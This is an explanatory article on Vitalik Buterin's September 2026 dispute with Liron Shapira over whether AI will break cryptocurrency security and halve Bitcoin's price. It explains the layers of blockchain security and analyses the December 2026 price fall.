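# Vitalik Buterin's September 2026 case that AI will not doom crypto security

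## How cryptocurrencies are secured and where AI could attack them

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer who co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain network behind the currency ether. In September 2026 he disputed the investor Liron Shapira's prediction that AI could undermine Bitcoin's security and halve its price within two years. The OECD's *Debate Over AI-Driven Threats to Bitcoin's Security and Value* (2026) summarises the exchange. Buterin answered that crypto networks can adapt and that AI can also help defenders, above all by making mathematical proofs about software practical.

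A cryptocurrency is money that exists as entries in a shared ledger, the blockchain. Thousands of computers each keep a copy, and no bank or company has the authority to correct it, so its security depends on layers of mathematics and software, and on the care of its users. These layers fail in different ways, so an AI that became very good at finding bugs would threaten different layers from one that became very good at number theory. We can see these layers by following a single payment, in which Alice sends Bob a tenth of a bitcoin.

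### The private key and the wallet

Alice's bitcoins are recorded on the ledger, not on her phone, together with a condition for spending them. Alice has a private key, which is a random whole number between 1 and roughly 2^256, or about 10^77. Her wallet is the program or device that stores and uses this number. Anyone who learns the number can spend the coins.

Guessing a truly random private key is practically impossible, so attackers target the code and the key's owner instead. Malware can read the key from a computer's memory. A faulty random-number generator may draw keys from a range small enough for a thief to search. A fake support agent may persuade the owner to type out their recovery phrase, the list of words from which a wallet rebuilds its keys. AI could help with all of these attacks, for example by searching wallet code for flaws or writing the fake agent's messages.

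"Hot" wallets, whose keys sit on a computer connected to the internet, are the most exposed, with or without AI. According to *BTCPay Urges Shutdown After Bitcoin Hot Wallet Drains* (Brooks, 2026), at the start of November 2026 the project behind BTCPay Server, a program merchants run to take bitcoin payments, urged operators to shut down after reports that attackers were draining hot wallets. Keeping the key on a device that never goes online removes much of the software risk but not the human risk.

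### The digital signature

To pay Bob, Alice's wallet writes a transaction and signs it. A digital signature is a code made with the private key that anyone can check with a matching public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum both compute the public key on an elliptic curve called secp256k1, the set of points that satisfy y² = x³ + 7 in arithmetic modulo a large prime. There is a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Starting from a fixed point G that everybody knows, the wallet computes

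Q = d · G

which means G added to itself d times, where d is the private key and Q the public key. Repeated doubling gets this done in a few hundred steps even when d is enormous. Going backwards, from Q to d, is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and the best published method for an ordinary computer needs about 2^128 operations. Cryptographers express this as 128 bits of security.

The mathematical weak point is that nobody has proved there is no much faster way to compute private keys from public ones. Anyone who found one could forge signatures without access to a wallet. This possibility is no longer remote enough to ignore, since Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though the companies did not name the algorithms.

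Good mathematics can also fail through bad code. Bitcoin has historically relied on a signature scheme called ECDSA, while its newer Taproot outputs use another called Schnorr, as Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, explains. ECDSA needs a fresh secret number, k, for every signature. The signature is a pair of numbers: r, which depends only on k, and

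s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

Here n is a public constant of the curve and z is a hash of the transaction. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint that is infeasible to reverse or forge; Bitcoin uses one called SHA-256. Signing the hash ties the signature to this payment, so the signature becomes invalid if a thief changes the recipient. But if a wallet uses the same k for two different transactions, an onlooker has two equations in two unknowns, k and the private key d, and can solve for d with school algebra. An attacker can find that mistake by reading the wallet's code carefully, without any new mathematics.

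### Client software

The wallet passes the transaction to computers running client software, the program people use to take part in the network. Each client independently checks that the signature is valid and that Alice has not already spent the coins. An attacker would look for a flaw in these checks. In August 2010, someone exploited an arithmetic error in Bitcoin's client to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the rules allow at most 21 million. Developers published a corrected client within hours, and the miners who installed it built a longer chain without the bogus coins.

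Ethereum's clients have more to get right because they also run programs on the Ethereum Virtual Machine, and those programs are exposed to any bugs in it. CC (2026) points out in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* that even the addition instruction in one leading client has been tested only on a finite set of examples, not proven correct for every input.

Ethereum's main defence is that separate teams write its clients, including geth, reth and besu, so a mistake in one tends to show up as a disagreement with the others. That defence is weaker when most participants run the same client, and CC predicts that it will disappear if Ethereum moves to zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which run a program and produce a short proof that the run was correct. Clients would then check the proof instead of running the program themselves, so the one implementation behind the proof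 would have to be right.

### Mining and validation

Alice's transaction now waits in a public pool of pending payments until a miner puts it in a block. Bitcoin uses proof of work to decide who may add the next block. Miners keep changing a number in the block's header and hashing the header until the result falls below a target, which the network adjusts so that a block appears about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so to rewrite an old payment, an attacker must redo the work for that block and all later ones faster than everyone else combined. An attacker with more than half of the computing power could do this and take back their own recent payments, but they could not spend Alice's coins without her signature.

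A mathematical shortcut in SHA-256 would give its finder a large advantage in mining. Stone (2026) notes in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that the signature scheme uses different mathematics, so a break in one need not affect the other. Quantum computers are a separate threat. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) judge quantum attacks on proof of work infeasible but attacks on signatures a serious prospect. Their analysis does not rule out a new discovery about SHA-256, but it suggests that signatures are the greater concern.

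Ethereum gave up mining in 2022. Its validators lock up ether as a deposit and vote on blocks. They also sign those votes using elliptic curves, so a break in the underlying mathematics could affect more of Ethereum than of Bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised more than half of the validators could rewrite long stretches of the ledger.

### Smart contracts

A plain bitcoin payment ends when a block records it. If Alice had paid in USDC, a token on Ethereum that tracks the dollar, her payment would also have gone through a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to the rules in its code.

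Anyone can read a contract's code, so an attacker can copy it, run it privately and test attacks at almost no cost. AI is well suited to this work. The attacker needs a series of permitted calls that pays out more than the designers intended, and every instruction in it may work properly. The standard example uses a flash loan, which lets someone borrow a very large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. A thief can use the money to push up a token's price on one contract, borrow against the inflated price on another, repay the loan and keep the difference. The fault is that the designers failed to foresee this, and, as CC notes, a proof that the virtual machine adds correctly does nothing to stop it.

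### Public keys that stay hidden

Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of the public key. Until Alice first spends from such an address, outsiders can see the hash but not the key, unless she has revealed the key elsewhere. An attacker with a shortcut for the discrete logarithm problem would need the public key to use it, so they would first have to reverse the hash function, which is an unrelated problem.

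The extra protection ends when she spends, because clients need the public key to check her signature. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "on-spend" attacks, in which the thief must find the private key before the network records the payment, from "at-rest" attacks, in which the public key has been visible for a long time and the thief has days or more. For an on-spend attack, the thief has about ten minutes on Bitcoin, 12 seconds on Ethereum and 400 milliseconds on Solana, another large blockchain.

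So the speed of an attack matters. According to Torpey, when the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake warned in October 2026 that ECDSA might break, he meant recovering a private key in, for example, a week on a large cluster of graphics chips. An attack that slow would finish days too late to affect Alice's payment. It could still empty any address whose public key stays visible, so Drake recommended moving funds to new addresses with hidden public keys.

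Many coins lack this protection. If Alice receives more money at an address she has already spent from, the public key for the new coins is already visible. An ordinary Ethereum account uses one address for everything, so its public key stays visible after the first outgoing payment. Some Bitcoin outputs show the public key from the start. These include Taproot outputs and an early type called pay-to-public-key, which secures over 1.7 million bitcoins according to Babbush and colleagues. In all, about 6.26 million bitcoins, or 31% of the supply, are at addresses with visible keys, according to figures from the analytics firm Glassnode that Stone cites.

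### Why thefts are hard to reverse

If a thief does get Alice's key and sends her coins away, the transaction carries a valid signature and nothing to distinguish the thief from Alice. A bank would have further safeguards and might be able to cancel the transfer. Babbush and colleagues observe that blockchains tend to offer no recourse, so one forged signature is enough for an unrecoverable theft. To reverse it, the people who run the network would have to agree to override the ledger, and by then the thief may have passed the coins on to someone who took them in good faith.

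Cryptocurrency networks have reversed thefts, but rarely. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. The next month, most of the Ethereum network adopted a one-off rule change that let investors reclaim the money. A minority refused on principle and kept the old ledger, which survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Victims are more likely to recover their money when a company has power over the tokens or accounts involved. Bitcoin has no issuer, but the issuer of USDC can freeze tokens, and an exchange can block a thief's account.

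### Three kinds of repair

A bug in client software is usually the easiest to fix. The rules are sound but the program doesn't follow them, so developers publish a corrected version and operators install it. Operators need to do so quickly because the published fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI could shorten the time attackers need to develop an exploit, a working method of abusing it.

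Replacing a signature scheme changes a blockchain's rules, so it takes social consensus, meaning agreement among the blockchain's users, developers and miners or validators. If a large group refuses, the network can split, as Ethereum did. Bitcoin's proposal for quantum resistance, BIP-360, was still a draft in October 2026, according to Stone. *Coinbase Lays Out How It Thinks Bitcoin Should Prepare* (Torpey, 2026) quotes a list the exchange published that month of what a good plan would have to do. The plan should protect both exposed and new funds, fit within Bitcoin's limited block space, keep independent checking affordable, work for ordinary wallets as well as institutions, and provide for coins that "cannot or will not move".

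Block space alone is a hard constraint on adopting post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of the US standards for it, take at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for ECDSA. Babbush and colleagues recall that earlier proposals that would have raised the bandwidth needed to run a Bitcoin node ended in disputes and splits.

Ethereum has more cryptography to replace. It currently uses ECDSA for payments, BLS for validators' votes and KZG for checking large batches of data, and a proposed upgrade would replace all three, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*. The target for Ethereum's post-quantum and AI-resistant upgrades is mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*.

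Even then, each owner must move their funds to the new scheme, which people who have lost their keys cannot do. Babbush and colleagues estimate that dormant bitcoins vulnerable to quantum attack may total 2.3 million, and the community will have to decide whether to destroy such coins or leave them for whoever breaks the keys first.

Smart contracts need a third approach, because updating the client doesn't fix a flawed contract. Some developers make the code replaceable. A small front contract forwards every call to a second contract that holds the logic, and whoever holds an administrator's key can point the front contract to a new version. This allows a fast repair, but it also makes the key worth stealing. Other developers make their contracts unchangeable so that users don't have to trust anyone. If such a contract has a flaw and no emergency stop, the developers can only deploy a replacement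 and ask users to move their assets, while the old contract stays open to attack.

| Layer | Possible AI attack | Who can repair it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Private key and wallet | Find flaws in wallet code; deceive the owner | Wallet makers update the software; owners move funds to a new key |
| Digital signature | Compute private keys from visible public keys | The community agrees on a new scheme; owners move their funds to it |
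| Client software | Find a flaw in the checks on transactions | Developers publish a fix; operators install it |
| Mining or validation | Find a shortcut in SHA-256 (Bitcoin); forge validators' votes (Ethereum) | The community agrees to change the rules |
| Smart contract | Find a series of calls that drains the assets | The administrator changes the code, if the contract allows it; otherwise developers deploy a replacement and users move |

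## The September 2026 claim and Buterin's answer

Liron Shapira is a Silicon Valley angel investor who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the risks of AI. On 6 September 2026 he wrote on X that he had 50% confidence that "BTC prices will crash 50%+ in the next 2 years". The cause would be AI undermining what people had imagined were Bitcoin's guarantees of security or robustness, but he did not single out any one of the layers described above. Buterin replied the next day that he took the opposite side. Crowdfund Insider, a financial technology news site, quoted Shapira's post and the opening of Buterin's, and summarised the rest.

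### What Shapira predicted

The forecast comes true only if Bitcoin loses half its price and AI is the reason. A crash caused by a recession or a new tax would not count. So anyone who gives the forecast a 50% chance should give a crash from any cause a somewhat higher one, unless they think only AI could cause a crash.

iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin minimiza riesgos a enfrentar por Bitcoin* (2026), a report from an Argentine business site, blurs Shapira's claim by presenting the crash as an unqualified prediction and applying the 50% to the chance that AI will challenge Bitcoin's perceived security. Shapira applied it to the whole chain of events, which is a more cautious claim about the price but a stronger one about AI.

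Shapira's wording is also broad about what would go wrong. The OECD entry describes a warning about attacks on Bitcoin's cryptography, but he wrote about what people *imagined* the guarantees to be. A forged signature would fit that description, as would a serious bug in the client software or a run of wallet thefts that frightened investors while the protocol kept working. Because the forecast is about a price, which depends on what buyers believe, a credible researcher's announcement that a break was close might even be enough.

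Bitcoin was trading near $80,000 when Shapira posted, so Crowdfund Insider takes the forecast to mean a price below $40,000 by 2028. But "crash 50%+" could also describe a fall from a later peak. If bitcoin climbed to $120,000 and then dropped to $60,000, it would have crashed by half without falling to $40,000. Shapira also does not specify whether, for the forecast to be correct, the price has to stay down until the two years are over or only touch the lower level once.

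### Buterin's reasons

Buterin gave his reasons in a few lines, with little argument for any of them. He began by saying he was "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term". On its own, this barely addresses the forecast, which ends in September 2028, because someone could expect software to be far safer in 2035 than it is today and still expect a terrible 2027.

He seems to have seen this, because in the same sentence he called "getting the transition" the primary problem. The phrase appears to lack a word, probably "right", and Crowdfund Insider paraphrases it as managing the transition period. He meant the time in which AI finds flaws in existing software faster than people repair or replace it. In May he had already described the current period as a transitional challenge rather than a permanent shift in favour of attackers, according to the news page of the crypto exchange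 MEXC.

Software can become secure in the long run and still go through a dangerous two years first, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 exploitable flaws and nobody adds new ones. AI tools, used by both attackers and defenders, find ten a month, while the maintainers can repair only four. The danger peaks after ten months, when the tools have found every flaw but 60 are still open. The maintainers need another 15 months to repair those. After 25 months, slightly longer than Shapira's two years, the software has no exploitable flaws left, which is the long-term outcome Buterin expects. With faster repairs, the backlog might never form. Buterin and Shapira could therefore agree about where software security is heading and disagree only about how quickly flaws will be found and repaired, or about how much damage investors would tolerate in the meantime.

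Buterin also expected Bitcoin to handle well "at least any issues that do not require social consensus", meaning problems that can be fixed without the community agreeing to change the rules. Crowdfund Insider and iProUP both give the example of attacks on the network layer, the connections through which computers pass transactions and blocks to each other. In one such attack, an attacker takes over all of a computer's connections and controls which version of the ledger it sees. Developers can make this harder by changing how the Bitcoin software picks its connections, and each operator can install the new version without waiting for anybody else.

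Buterin also mentioned updates by mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Pools make quick repairs easier because a handful of them produce most of Bitcoin's blocks. Developers can contact a few pool operators privately and protect much of the mining power before disclosing the flaw. They did something like this in September 2018, when they released a fix for a client bug but at first described only its milder effect, crashing other people's computers. A couple of days later, after much of the mining power had upgraded, they revealed that the bug could also have let a miner create extra bitcoins.

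That precedent supports Buterin, but the developers assumed that attackers would not work out the worse effect from the published fix in those few days. AI would make that assumption riskier.

With the words "at least", Buterin limited his claim about Bitcoin to problems that don't need social consensus. He left open whether Bitcoin would handle the others well. Those take the longest to fix, and the most important fix among them is replacing the signature scheme.

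His last reason was that the chance of an actual break in Bitcoin's hash functions or its proof of work was "tiny", though he gave no figure. If a miner with 5% of Bitcoin's computing power secretly discovered a shortcut that let each machine do the work of ten, that miner would have 50 units of effective power against the others' 95. That is about 34% of the total, which would be very profitable but not a majority. To pass 50%, the shortcut would have to make the machines more than 19 times as fast. If the method became public, the other miners would adopt it, the network would raise the difficulty, and the advantage would disappear. A modest improvement in attacks on SHA-256 would not bring Bitcoin down, although a large and secret one could.

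But neither Crowdfund Insider nor iProUP reports a similar estimate for digital signatures. This omission is serious because signatures are the greater concern and an estimate for hashes does not carry over to them. Crowdfund Insider still concludes that Buterin treats "core cryptographic collapse" as remote, a stronger conclusion than the reasons it reports can support. The "tiny" estimate would not cover a sudden break of Bitcoin's elliptic curve, nor would his confidence about repairs, since a new signature scheme needs social consensus. Buterin's reply is therefore weakest on one of the most direct ways Shapira could turn out to be right.

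Buterin's reply is stronger against the idea that AI will overwhelm Bitcoin with ordinary bugs. Even on that point, he was mostly addressing whether the network would keep working, while Shapira was predicting the price of its coins. Repairing a flaw in six hours would be a success for the network, but investors who had believed such flaws were impossible might still sell.

### A supply of other hard problems

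The same night, Buterin posted a separate thread about the many hard problems that cryptography can be based on. This is relevant to the gap about signatures, because if there are plenty of other problems to switch to, it matters much less that one turns out to be easy.

Cryptographers need problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as the elliptic-curve problem behind Bitcoin's signatures. Other schemes use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where the hard task is to find an especially short path from one grid point to another. Others use error-correcting codes, where the task is to recover a message after someone has deliberately garbled it. A fast method for the elliptic-curve problem would not automatically solve the lattice or code problems.

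It is even possible to build signatures from a hash function alone. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way to do it in 1979:

1. Alice creates 256 pairs of random numbers and keeps them secret. She publishes the hash of every number, and these 512 hashes are her public key.
2. To sign a transaction, she hashes it, which gives a string of 256 bits.
3. For each bit she reveals one number from the matching pair: the first number if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1.
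4. Bob hashes the revealed numbers and checks them against her public key.

Changing the transaction changes its hash, so a thief would need some of the numbers that Alice kept back, and could get them only by reversing the hash function. The thread is relevant to Buterin's "tiny" estimate because, if hash functions remain secure, signatures can still be secure even after every elliptic curve has been broken.

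A Lamport signature made with 32-byte numbers takes 8,192 bytes, more than 100 times as much as an ECDSA signature, and Alice can safely use each key only once. SLH-DSA, a 2024 US standard that also relies only on hashes, removes the one-use limit, but its smallest signatures still take 7,856 bytes, which is a lot given Bitcoin's limited block space.

So an abundance of hard problems resolves the worry that cryptographers might run out of replacements, but it does little to shorten the time a replacement takes. That is again a transition problem, and Bitcoin cannot solve it with a client update alone.

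### The bet that was not a bet

Buterin also wrote that about 90% of his net worth already depended on his side of the question being right. Haberler's *Yapay zeka Bitcoin'i düşürecek mi?* (2026), a report from a Turkish news site, accurately attributes this exposure to his existing holdings. Buterin and Shapira made no bet with each other.

Most of those holdings are in ether, not bitcoin. According to Crowdfund Insider, Buterin said in May 2026 that ether made up nearly 90% of his net worth. The rest was in "on-chain fiat", tokens that track ordinary currencies, which he had already committed to open-source projects. To connect his ether to a forecast about bitcoin, he added in parentheses that he assumed Shapira would take a similar view of Ethereum. That assumption is reasonable for signatures, because both networks use the same elliptic curve for payments. A mining shortcut would not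 affect Ethereum directly, because it no longer has miners, but a collapse of bitcoin would probably lower ether's price too.

The exposure is certainly large. If ether lost half its price and everything else stayed the same, he would lose

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

or 45% of his wealth. Crowdfund Insider calls his remarks a "high-conviction statement" on these grounds. But the sum shows how much a crash would cost him, and the probability of a crash appears nowhere in it. He would lose the same 45% whether he thought the chance was 1% or 40%.

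His decision to keep the ether does contain a little information, and we can work out roughly how much. Suppose he thinks ether will halve with probability p and will otherwise rise by a fraction g. On average, holding ether breaks even when

g × (1 − p) = 0.5 × p

which gives g = 0.5p / (1 − p). For different probabilities of a crash, this is the gain he would need to expect in the good case:

| Probability that ether halves | Gain needed otherwise |
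|---|---|
| 10% | about 6% |
| 25% | about 17% |
| 40% | about 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 450% |

Ether's price moves so much that a gain of a third over two years would not be surprising. An investor could therefore put the chance of a crash at 40%, not far from Shapira's figure, and still hold ether. A cautious investor would want a larger gain than the table shows before putting 90% of their wealth into one asset. Even so, only a very pessimistic view, such as a 90% chance of a crash, would be hard to reconcile with the holdings.

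Even this assumes that he holds ether purely as an investment. As a co-founder of Ethereum, he may also keep it to support the project, or because he worries that a large sale would alarm other holders and push down the price. He also bears the risk of a fall in ether from any cause, while Shapira's forecast concerns only a fall in bitcoin caused by AI. If he put the total chance of a crash at 30%, his portfolio would look the same whether he put the chance of one caused by AI at 3% or 20%.

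A real wager would have revealed more, because it needs odds. At even odds, Buterin should accept if he thinks Shapira's chance of being right is below 50%. If he offered to risk $4 to win $1, he would show that he puts it below 20%, since at exactly 20% his expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $4 = 0. At $99 to $1, the threshold would be 1%. Taking "the opposite side" of a 50% forecast commits him only to a probability below 50%.

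We also can't infer much from the absence of a wager. Buterin's fortune would shrink if he lost the bet, even before he paid out, so betting would add to a risk he already carries. He could decline for that reason alone, however confident he was. The two would also have had to agree on how to decide whether AI had caused a crash, which could be harder than agreeing on the odds.

### The reports of mid-September

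A second round of coverage, between 16 and 18 September, described a different claim. Singh's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* (2026), a report on the crypto news site CoinGape, summarised the rejected view as the claim that AI hacking means a "cybersecurity doomsday" and a crypto crash. The next day, Haberler's *Buterin'den kriptoda yapay zeka korkusuna yanıt* (2026) described it as the view that AI-assisted attacks will *inevitably* bring down crypto security.

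Shapira had made no such claim on 6 September. He gave even odds, which is consistent with rejecting inevitability. Singh's summary does not attribute the doomsday claim to anyone, and the fact that the two stories appeared ten days apart is not enough reason to attribute it to Shapira. It is also unclear whether the outlets were reporting a new post by Buterin or returning to arguments he had made earlier in the year.

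These reports describe a more active role for AI in defense. In the exchange with Shapira, Buterin was optimistic about security in the long run, but the reported reasons did not explain how it would improve. Haberler's second report gives part of the explanation, which is that people can use the same technology to make software safer. Decrypt, another crypto news site, reported his argument that AI could help verify entire software systems. This refers to formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. If AI can write such proofs with little effort, defenders could rule out whole classes of flaws in advance instead of having to find each flaw before attackers do.

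Singh's headline ends with the words "But There's a Catch", but the summary does not identify the catch. It may be the transition, which Buterin had called the primary problem on 7 September, but that is a guess. The other reservation he stated on record that month was about Bitcoin, where he limited his confidence to problems that its community can fix without first having to agree.

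## Reactions, and what the Bitcoin price can show

The exchange drew many headlines in September but very little argument. Crowdfund Insider describes a split between people who fear that AI will find weaknesses in SHA-256 fast enough to destroy confidence and people who expect ordinary upgrades to be enough, but it names only Shapira and Buterin. *KI-Gefahr für Krypto* (2026), a German report, describes the same disagreement. Neither Crowdfund Insider nor iProUP carries a follow-up from Shapira or a response from a named Bitcoin developer, cryptographer or AI-risk researcher, so any claim that "the Bitcoin community" or "security experts" took one side that month would be a guess.

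iProUP did add something to the two posts. It set them beside recent incidents: the permanent closure of LNP2Pbot, a service for trading bitcoin between individuals, flaws in Coldcard wallets, and a hack of Liquid, a separate network that carries bitcoin-backed tokens. It also cites the security firm Blockaid, which counted 240% more security incidents in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is 3.4 times as many in half the time, or almost seven times the earlier rate. iProUP's argument is that AI makes flaws cheaper to find, so less skilled attackers can join in, but that attacks on the services around Bitcoin don't imply an equal weakness in its core protocol.

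This supports Buterin on security but less so on price, because a buyer who has just read about a flawed wallet may not care which layer failed. Blockaid's figure also covers incidents in general, so it doesn't show how many of them AI caused.

The Motley Fool, an investment-advice company, used Buterin's statement about security in an argument aimed at investors. The argument assumes that security determines the price. But Bitcoin lost about 78% of its value between November 2021 and November 2022 while the network went on processing payments as designed, so a sound protocol is not enough to hold up the price. The argument also assumes that the price does not already reflect that security. If buyers at $80,000 took it for granted that nobody could forge a signature, confirming this gives them no reason to pay $90,000.

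### How often Bitcoin loses half its value

Forecasting that a broad share index will halve within two years would be extraordinary, but Bitcoin has fallen by half or more many times. The prices below are rounded, and early prices differed noticeably between exchanges.

| Peak | Low | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011, $32 | November 2011, $2 | 94% |
| April 2013, $266 | April 2013, $50 | 81% |
| November 2013, $1,150 | January 2015, $170 | 85% |
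| December 2017, $19,700 | December 2018, $3,200 | 84% |
| June 2019, $13,900 | March 2020, $3,900 | 72% |
| April 2021, $64,800 | June 2021, $28,800 | 56% |
| November 2021, $69,000 | November 2022, $15,500 | 78% |
| October 2025, $126,200 | February 2026, $60,000 | 52% |

Every row starts at a peak, which nobody can recognise at the time, so the table exaggerates the risk from an ordinary day. A fairer base rate is how often Bitcoin's price fell by at least half within two years after an arbitrary date. We can estimate this by doubling each low and counting how long Bitcoin had traded above that level in the previous two years. For example, the low of $15,500 in November 2022 doubles to $31,000, and Bitcoin had traded above $31,000 for about 16 months, so the price fell by at least half from any day in those months. The same count for every low since January 2011 gives roughly 55 months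 out of 167, or about a third.

If the price has to be at half or less on the last day of the two years, the rate drops below one in ten. Shapira did not specify which condition he meant, and the difference matters a lot. Both rates are rough and come from a handful of crashes, not 167 independent trials.

A third is the rate for crashes from every cause, whereas Shapira put 50% on crashes caused by AI. Suppose the ordinary causes keep their one-in-three chance and strike independently of AI. Then the total chance of a halving is

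1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.67

or about twice the historical rate. Shapira's forecast therefore does need AI to make Bitcoin much riskier than it has usually been. But somebody who thinks AI is irrelevant to Bitcoin should still allow about one chance in three that the price touches $40,000 by September 2028, unless they have some reason to think that Bitcoin has become calmer.

### The fall to $40,906

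Bitcoin almost reached that threshold within three months. It fell 23% in November 2026, as investors pulled more than $6.2 billion that month out of US exchange-traded funds that hold it, according to The Korea Daily's *Bitcoin crash* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic published research describing theoretical weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

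CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why* reports that Bitcoin was trading above $59,000 that day and fell to about $51,000 the next. Over the weekend it fell to $40,906, according to ynet's *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש* (2026). International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026) reports that it was back above $48,000 by Monday 7 December, after the leading AI labs gave assurances.

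The low was 48.9% below $80,000, so Bitcoin missed the threshold by $906. The result depends on the starting price, though. Bitcoin had recently been above $82,000 when Shapira posted, and the December low was below half of that, which is just over $41,000. Using this earlier high favors Shapira, because it came before his forecast.

Buterin's holdings, which he had described as his side of the wager, also lost value. Ether was around $1,300 on 5 December, a level last seen at the end of 2022, according to International Business Times' *The Bitcoin Crash Is Showing No Signs Of Abating* (2026).

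### Separating AI from the other causes

The fall to $60,000 in February had a different reported cause. According to The Defiant's *Weekly Recap*, traders suspected that hedge funds investing borrowed money had been forced to sell quickly. Some suspected funds based in Hong Kong because of unusual trading in asset manager BlackRock's Bitcoin fund. This was speculation and may be wrong, but it involves neither AI nor a flaw in Bitcoin.

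The case that AI was a cause is much stronger for December. Bitcoin fell by more than 5.5% within four and a half hours of the agencies' warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. It is hard to attribute such a fast fall to a slow change in the economy. James Butterfill, head of research at the crypto asset manager CoinShares, attributed the next day's selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptographic security, as Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reports. CoinShares had just projected that Bitcoin would generally trade between $60,000 and $90,000 until inflation was clearly falling, but by the weekend it was almost a third below the bottom of that range.

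*Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the data firm Trading Economics, which also blamed the fall in Bitcoin's price on a $6.3 billion hack of the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation, and expectations of tighter monetary policy.

Bitcoin fell 26% before the warning, from $80,000 in September to $59,000 on 2 December, and another 31% from there to the low. If the warning had never come and the price had stayed at $59,000, it would not have nearly halved. But a 31% fall from $80,000 would have stopped at about $55,500. It took both declines to bring the price close to $40,000, so AI could be a necessary cause of a crash without being a sufficient one. Shapira's phrase "because of AI" could mean either a necessary or a sufficient cause.

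The split is also only approximate. Justin Drake had warned in October that AI might break Bitcoin's signatures, so some of the earlier decline may reflect the same fear, and some of the selling after 2 December may have been unrelated to the warning.

The Jerusalem Post's *The blow that crushed bitcoin* goes too far by attributing bitcoin's whole 46% fall in 2026 to fears of AI hacking. Bitcoin began the year at about $87,000 and had already lost about $28,000 before the warning, which is about 70% of the fall.

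AI could also lower Bitcoin's price without threatening its security. Barry Bannister, chief equity strategist at the investment bank Stifel, told the Wall Street Journal that AI had replaced crypto as investors' "new toy", according to The Korea Daily. Selling Bitcoin to buy AI shares lowers its price just as panic selling does. Benzinga Future Finance's *So, Bitcoin Down 45% Doesn't Mean It Failed?* describes a scenario by Citrini Research in which AI succeeds and both the S&P 500 and crypto crash as investors cut their debts. AI could halve Bitcoin's price in either of these ways without making Shapira right, because his forecast was about security.

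### How fear alone can cause a crash

Bitcoin's price fell without anyone having to break its security, a possibility that PYMNTS's *Crypto’s AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) describes in its title. *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* (Stone, 2026) points out that the US statement named no algorithm or coin and denied an "immediate and widespread threat". The exchange Coinbase had already explained that Anthropic's research did not affect the signatures that Bitcoin and Ethereum use today, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026).

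Some of this selling may have been reasonable. Suppose a bitcoin is worth V if the cryptography holds and nothing if it fails, and investors give failure a probability p. Then

price = (1 − p) × V

If investors had ignored the danger before the warning, V was about $59,000. A price of $40,906 then implies p ≈ 31%, and the rebound to $48,000 implies p ≈ 19%. The price could therefore fall by almost a third if investors saw a break as a serious possibility, even if none of them thought it likely.

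Still, investors' actual estimates probably did not go from nothing to 31% and back to 19% in five days, when they had so few details. Some investors were probably trying to sell before everyone else did. Others were forced to sell because they had bought with borrowed money. Inquisitr reports $2.2 billion of these forced sales, called liquidations, in 24 hours. A trader who puts up $10,000 and borrows $40,000 to buy bitcoin loses the entire $10,000 if the price falls 20%, so the exchange sells the position before then. The sale pushes the price down a little more, which can force the sale of other traders' positions.

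Reassurance from people with an interest in Bitcoin did not stop the selling. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns a large amount of Bitcoin, wrote on 3 December that Bitcoin can upgrade its cryptography and that developers were already preparing. He did not say how long the upgrade would take, and Strategy's shares fell 15% the same day. Elon Musk's statement, "Your Bitcoin is safe. (For now.)", gave no reasons. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, declared a "code red" and told employees that upgrading the company's cryptography was the top priority. He could consistently believe that Bitcoin was safe that week and that the work was urgent, but investors who heard both the reassurance and the alarm might well have paid more attention to the alarm.

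According to The Korea Daily, the research firm Kaiko noticed that bitcoins untouched for more than a decade had begun moving to new addresses. The newspaper thinks this was probably a security measure, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the owners were protecting their coins or preparing to sell them.

### Prices as evidence about security

Tangermann reports that Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, said Bitcoin's price had become a "prediction market" on whether its developers would install post-quantum cryptography before quantum computers arrive. The comparison is too strong. A contract in a prediction market pays out on one stated question. Someone who buys bitcoin can't bet on the cryptography alone, because the purchase is also a bet on interest rates, regulation, and other people's enthusiasm for bitcoin.

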